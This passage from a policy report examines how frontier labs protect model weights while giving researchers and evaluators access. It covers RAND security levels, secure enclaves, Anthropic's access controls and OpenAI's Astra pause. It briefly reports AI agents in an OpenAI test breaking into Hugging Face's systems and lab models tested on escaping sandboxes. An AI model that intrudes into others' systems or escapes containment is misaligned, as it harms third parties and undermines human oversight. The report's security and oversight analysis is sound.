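Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could adopt their system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. A company would have to remove direct access to the parameters. It would also have to limit the total size of the saved values, since a researcher could otherwise use the column trick. The intervention graph would make it easier to remove direct access, because a program can check a list of known operations more reliably than arbitrary code.

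Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code on a remote model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it isn't safe for several researchers to share one running model this way, so each needs a separate one. With a trillion-parameter model, each additional researcher would need another 2 TB of memory to hold another temporary copy of the weights.

### Stricter rules at SL4 and SL5

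SL4 is meant to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software to enforce the output limit and calls for hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth. The limit covers every connection to the protected machines, including connections that serve customers. RAND suggests setting it at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2 TB model, this is 100 GB a year, or about 800 tokens of text per second. A popular chatbot would easily exceed that, so its developer would need many separately protected installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit.

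Connections at SL4 also have to pass through special hardware that can't run arbitrary code. This hardware accepts only simple requests for the model to answer a prompt or, if necessary, to train on some data. Researchers who wanted to run their own code would apparently have to do so inside the protected area, which could be a whole data center. They might also have to give up familiar tools, because RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms, which depend on so many other packages, to fail its software review at this level.

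At SL5, RAND calls for an isolated network where nobody may work alone and several people have to approve anything that leaves. RAND caps outgoing data at 50 GB a month, or 600 GB a year. That is enough for more than two 4-bit copies of a 1 TB model, so the protection depends much more on the reviewers than on the cap.

For models in commercial use, RAND proposes sealed devices that can answer prompts and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Its later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes SL5 facilities with one-way data links and fixed software, which RAND says developers could build with proven technology. Fixed software is reasonable for a finished product, but a researcher who writes new code every day couldn't work with it.

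### Secure enclaves

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip normally has to decrypt them in memory to use them, and an administrator or intruder who controls the machine could read them there. Confidential computing, which RAND requires at SL4 when it is available, is meant to prevent this. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory with a key the rest of the machine can't read.

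The owner of the weights also needs to know which program the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the owner can check:

1. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates a hash of it.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer put in it.
3. The owner rebuilds the same software from public code, calculates the expected hashes, and compares them with the signed ones.
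4. If they match, the owner sends the encrypted weights.

The owner includes a fresh random number in the request so nobody can answer it with an old report. RAND adds that the enclave should run only audited programs, which should output only the model's response.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software called PySyft that organizations can use to agree on such programs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the basic procedure. A researcher proposes a question about a model, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In 2024, OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and AISI in an enclave, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The test used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of a secret one, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret test questions.

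The whole process took 28 minutes, of which moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation, even though they were all on the same call. That delay is acceptable for a test that an evaluator has planned in advance, but a researcher who wanted to try 20 variations in a day would need about nine hours of such calls, unless the developer approved a whole class of experiments at once.

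In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying AI systems, and Singapore's AI safety institute. They used unpublished prompts, some from the industry group MLCommons. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. Google's inference code and an evaluator's scoring method can also contain secrets, so the system lets each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions on an approved list.

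Trask and colleagues say the guarantees hold as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. The owner also has to trust the chip's lowest-level software, which is not public. If the secrets inside the chip leak, the signatures no longer prove anything. RAND warned in 2024 that the confidential computing then available for GPUs, the chips that run large models, didn't protect against physical attacks.

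Models too large for one chip create another problem. Google's trial used machines with a single Nvidia H100, which has 80 GB of memory, while a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would need at least 25 H100s. The 2024 pilot team noted that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about the model, and left this problem for future research.

A more basic limitation is that an enclave protects the weights from whoever controls the machine, but not from an approved program that returns them. Both pilots scored a model's answers to prompts, and checking that a program returns only scores is fairly easy. Programs for interpretability research are harder to check, because even a function that returns ordinary activations can reveal a layer's weights one column at a time. Trask and colleagues note that many evaluators still need direct access to the weights for work such as reading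 a model's activations or changing them to steer its behavior.

The team behind the 2024 pilot suggested using NNsight so that researchers could propose experiments without seeing all of a model's architecture. A developer could run such a system inside an enclave and add an output limit based on a single checkpoint. The enclave would protect the archive from administrators and intruders, and the output limit would protect it from the researchers. The enclave should slow computation by less than 5 percent, so the developer would probably spend much more on building the software and reviewing experiments than on the extra computing time.

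## How developers grant research access in practice

Outsiders can rarely see how frontier laboratories handle their weights, so most public knowledge about research access comes from the laboratories' own statements. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described controls that resemble parts of RAND's scheme and have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. There is much less independent evidence about how well these measures work.

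### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's levels depend on what a model can do, while RAND's similarly named SL3 refers to which attackers a developer can keep out. A company could therefore reach ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

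Anthropic counted more than 100 new security controls, of which researchers probably notice two-party authorization the most. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Few people therefore have read access at any given moment, though many may be eligible to request it, and stealing one person's account isn't enough to get the weights.

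Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed. To set the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect intrusions.

A limit that relies on detection can be far looser than RAND's yearly caps. Suppose a security team needs a day to notice and stop an unusual transfer, and wants to lose no more than a tenth of a 2 TB model in that time. It can allow 200 GB out per day, which is 3,650 times what a cap of 1 percent of the model's size per year would allow. Researchers could then export many more activations, but if nobody noticed the transfer, a thief could take the whole model in ten days.

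Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminals, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not governments that target the company specifically. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard will stop them. Two-party authorization would still hinder them, but under this definition Anthropic largely has to trust the researchers who work with the weights directly.

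Most of the evidence that the controls work comes from Anthropic. The company says that outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, and that it holds several standard security certifications. Its summary of the audit is weaker evidence than the auditors' own findings would be. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so the controls evidently had some gaps at the time.

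In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the controls, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the protections a model needs. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, the main change is that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has released one first. PC Gamer reports that the new version adds regular public roadmaps and risk reports.

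Neither change removes a control on the weights. But when Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections, it said it might remove or adjust them if Claude Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Since it could rewrite its central promise about releases, it could also rewrite its rules on access. The 2025 list is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic had built by then, but weaker evidence of what it does now.

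### How many people should have access

Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others saw no need. A cut would reduce the number of people a thief could bribe, threaten, impersonate or hack.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, favors strong protection for weights, but in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* he argues that restricting access can hold back research. If fewer employees can access the weights, some will find it harder to contribute. If a company also divides up information about its models and methods, fewer people will look at each research problem. Brundage thinks no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by half, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival, would be untenable. He adds that some extreme measures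 could destroy the advantage they were supposed to protect. For example, requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign citizens American laboratories depend on.

Brundage uses the 50 percent slowdown as an illustration and doesn't offer a measurement. He also says most security measures cause a much smaller slowdown.

Two-party authorization weakens the case for drastically cutting the number of readers. If each of a hundred readers has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a leak and can act alone, the yearly risk is about 9.5 percent. If a leak requires two of them, the chance that at least two go wrong in the same year is about 0.5 percent, which is lower than the 1 percent for ten readers who can each act alone. Even this overstates the risk of a conspiracy, because the two would also have to find each other.

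The calculation assumes that the second person would refuse a dishonest request. An approver who agrees to everything adds no protection. A researcher with a good reason to use the weights can also get approval honestly and then copy them. Two-party authorization is therefore a good defense against stolen accounts but a fairly poor one against theft by a trusted researcher.

Brundage favors an approach like RAND's permitted interfaces, because he thinks even researchers at these companies rarely need direct access to the weights. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which companies routinely protect even though billions of people depend on them. He suspects that protecting most training methods would cost too much because the methods are so easy to pass on.

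If Brundage is right, RAND's two groups of experts could both get most of what they want, but this depends on software that few companies have an incentive to build alone. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for free, well-documented programs that let employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to take it. He also wants them to support confidential computing, which by all accounts couldn't yet handle commercial-size models when he wrote. Until researchers have such tools, reducing their read access to the weights also reduces the research they can do.

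### The Astra pause

OpenAI said in 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage that held its research weights, and that traffic from its research environment could reach only approved internet addresses. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research environment, and some research stopped in the meantime.

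The best-documented part of this concerns Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, which took no part in the attack. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced stricter controls and paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet them. Two later OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), describe what else stopped and how it resumed.

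| Work that OpenAI stopped or delayed | How it resumed |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, right after the July attack | Through a more limited route at first, then one workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | At a smaller scale, under stricter controls |
| Internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new controls, from August 7 | As each workload moved to a more secure environment; many were still waiting on August 18 |
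| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | In full, on August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI was mainly trying to contain the models rather than prevent theft. Its August 7 list includes stronger protection and encryption for weights, but most of the other items isolate the model, restrict its tools or monitor what it does. The case is therefore only indirect evidence of how much guarding weights slows research. It is still useful, because a researcher who has to wait for a new environment loses the same time whatever the reason.

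OpenAI also set its rules by model rather than by type of experiment, and by August 18 it required its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra. A researcher who only wanted to record Astra's activations on a fixed set of texts, without giving it tools or code to run, would apparently have had to wait for the new environment too, even though such an experiment gives a model very little opportunity to attack anything. A policy that sorted experiments by what the model could do in them might have let some of this work continue.

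OpenAI chose to resume safety and alignment work in the new environments before any other research, which partly addresses the concern that security measures disrupt safety research most.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how long the delays were or how many experiments had stopped. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The first layer of this monitoring inspects the model's internal activity at every token, so OpenAI's security now depends partly on interpretability research, which needs access to the models.

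Journalists have independently confirmed little of this. Fortune (2026), relying on what OpenAI told reporters, reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own post lists the attack as one of two reasons for the changes.

The new arrangement is stricter than the one from 2024. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier models now train inside sandboxes and virtual machines on a cluster that is cut off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Cutting off the cluster should also make it harder for an outside thief to move weights out, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of employees who can read them.

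### Short tests before release

Developers have given outside evaluators early versions of their models for some time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI states that outside evaluators received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. These evaluators included the American and British safety institutes, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI later said it had given testers secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5.

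These tests were usually short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects their dates from public reports. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks.

In a week, researchers can run a prepared set of tests on one or two checkpoints. Tracing a behavior back through training, as Apollo and OpenAI did with o3, requires much longer access, a series of checkpoints, and staff who can explain what happened between them.

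Time can be the main obstacle even when evaluators have on-site access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days there in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' results as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

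### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies and several others then signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to accept independent assessment.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who knew of the talks as saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would carry information to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The same people said that both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish on October 5, though Anthropic's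 position seemed to have softened three days later. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic has also brought in METR. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave), and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

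| Evaluator and laboratory | What the evaluators examine | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from relevant checkpoints of that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models |
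| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is close to what a study of training dynamics needs, and much more than a week's access to a single snapshot.

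METR can compare different points in OpenAI's training run by sampling from checkpoints (giving them prompts and collecting their answers), without a copy of the weights or read access to them. Goodfire's work is harder to accommodate this way because it uses model internals, which can reveal the weights if researchers are allowed to export enough of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's premises, which should help.

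The critics mostly object to other restrictions, such as limits on talking to employees. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they tell evaluators what the evaluations have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work,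 and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The terms he quotes also limit what evaluators can publish. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

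In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators. Evaluators who have the checkpoints but can't ask what changed between them will struggle to explain their results.

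Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks much broader. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says the six have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

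Employee-level access to Anthropic's tools needn't include read access to its weights, since under the 2025 controls even employees had to request read access each time. Six more people can therefore study the models without necessarily being able to copy the weights. METR may also assess Anthropic's safety practices, so it could check whether controls such as two-party authorization work as the company describes, and its findings would be much better evidence than a laboratory's own account.

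So far, the laboratories seem more willing to let evaluators test checkpoints than talk with staff. This makes sense if they mainly fear losing trade secrets, which an evaluator could learn more easily from an engineer who speaks freely than by testing a checkpoint.

### The EU Code of Practice

These arrangements are voluntary, but European rules also affect both research access and efforts to limit copies of model weights. The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

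Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models should protect unreleased weights by keeping a register of every device and location that stores them, limiting how many people have direct access, and hardening the software through which anyone else uses them, for example by limiting its output. These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they also apply to archives of old checkpoints.

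Any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download is exempt. This rule would make sense for early checkpoints, many of which are worse than downloadable models. But the exemption covers models, and it is unclear whether a developer could apply it to a weak checkpoint of a strong model.

The same chapter generally requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test such models. The main exceptions are for models at least as safe as one already assessed, and for developers that have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Where the test calls for it, evaluators should have access to activations, gradients and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, developers should also consider the security risks of this access and protect the evaluations accordingly.

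A developer can satisfy both sets of duties most easily by having evaluators work with the weights where they are already stored. Sending a copy to an evaluator adds a location to the register and gives more people direct access to the files.

Neither set of duties requires a developer to keep intermediate checkpoints. A signatory could delete all of them when training ended and still let evaluators test the finished model. Deleting them would even reduce its work, because it would no longer have to protect them.
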